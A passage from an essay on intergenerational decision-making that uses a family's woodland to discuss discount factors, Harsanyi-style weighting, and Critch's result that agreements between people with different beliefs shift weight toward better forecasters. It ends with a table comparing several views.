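To see why, suppose that the sister's family cares only about wilderness and the brother's only about cities. The first sister already weights next year's wilderness at 0.9 of this year's, and counting her daughter's preferences can only raise that weight. A planner with a discount factor of 0.8 would have to give the daughter a negative weight. The planner therefore needs a factor above 0.9 for wilderness, and must use the same factor for cities because she has only one. If people's tastes vary enough, a planner who respects all generations must be more patient than anyone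 alive.

This is the most encouraging of these results, but it doesn't give everyone an equal say. In the table, each owner in year 2 has a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.5 for each of the first owners. The relative weights also change over time. In year 0, an owner from year 1 counts two and a half times as much as one from year 2, but if the planner uses the same table a year later, the year 1 owner counts ten times as much. The planner's ranking stays the same only because these changes cancel out in the totals. If everyone had equal weight, the totals would be in the proportions 1, 1.7 and 2.23, which don't follow any constant discount factor. An agent could still use them consistently by fixing the whole sum at the start and continuing to count owners who have died, as U does.

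### People who expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that group members agree about probabilities. When they don't, as with Dai's two AIs and the locked safe, constant weights can leave everyone worse off by their own estimates.

Suppose the sister wants to replant the wood with oak and the brother wants pine. Each values their own choice at 10 and the other's at 0. They will replant in ten years. She is 90% sure those years will be wet, and he is 90% sure they will be dry. If they toss a coin, each expects 5. If they agree to plant oak after a wet decade and pine after a dry one, each expects 9, so both prefer this agreement to the coin toss.

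An agent that carries out this agreement has to change its weights as it learns:

**new weight ∝ starting weight × the probability that the person gave to what happened.**

After a wet decade, the sister's preferences count nine times as much as her brother's. Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that, in general, efficient agreements between people with different beliefs shift weight over time towards those who predicted better. Desai, Critch and Russell developed the result in 2018 for machines that serve several people.

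The formula closely resembles the one for keeping the first plan about felling the wood, with a probability in place of the discount factor. The two are alike because, as Jackson and Yariv note, a person who discounts future years is mathematically similar to one who assigns probabilities to possible states of the world. In both cases, the group treats its members equally at the start and then keeps to what they agreed, even though their weights become unequal later.

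I doubt that this kind of efficiency has much moral force. The sister and brother expect 18 between them from a decision that will yield 10, so at least one of them is badly mistaken. If a wet decade is as likely as a dry one, each really has an expectation of 5, the same as with the coin. They both accept the agreement only because they disagree about the weather.

It also doesn't help the thirty. They made no forecasts before they were born, so they couldn't have gained any weight from the three. An agent could invent forecasts on their behalf, but then their share of the land would depend on how good the agent's guesses were.

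### What each view gives up

The table compares the main views on five conditions. "Own time" is the standing aim under which each generation governs its own period. A larger population doesn't help satisfy this aim, but people who are easier to please can. The last column doesn't apply to Feng and Ke's planner, because their model has a fixed population.

| View | Ranking never reverses | Rule singles out no date | Later people count equally | Follows the living whenever they all agree | Gains nothing by choosing who will exist |
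|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| U′ | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| U″ | Yes | No | No | Only at T0 | Yes |
| Own time | Yes | Yes | Yes, in their own period | Only about their own period | In part |
| Feng and Ke's planner | Yes | Yes | No, but everyone has some weight | No | – |
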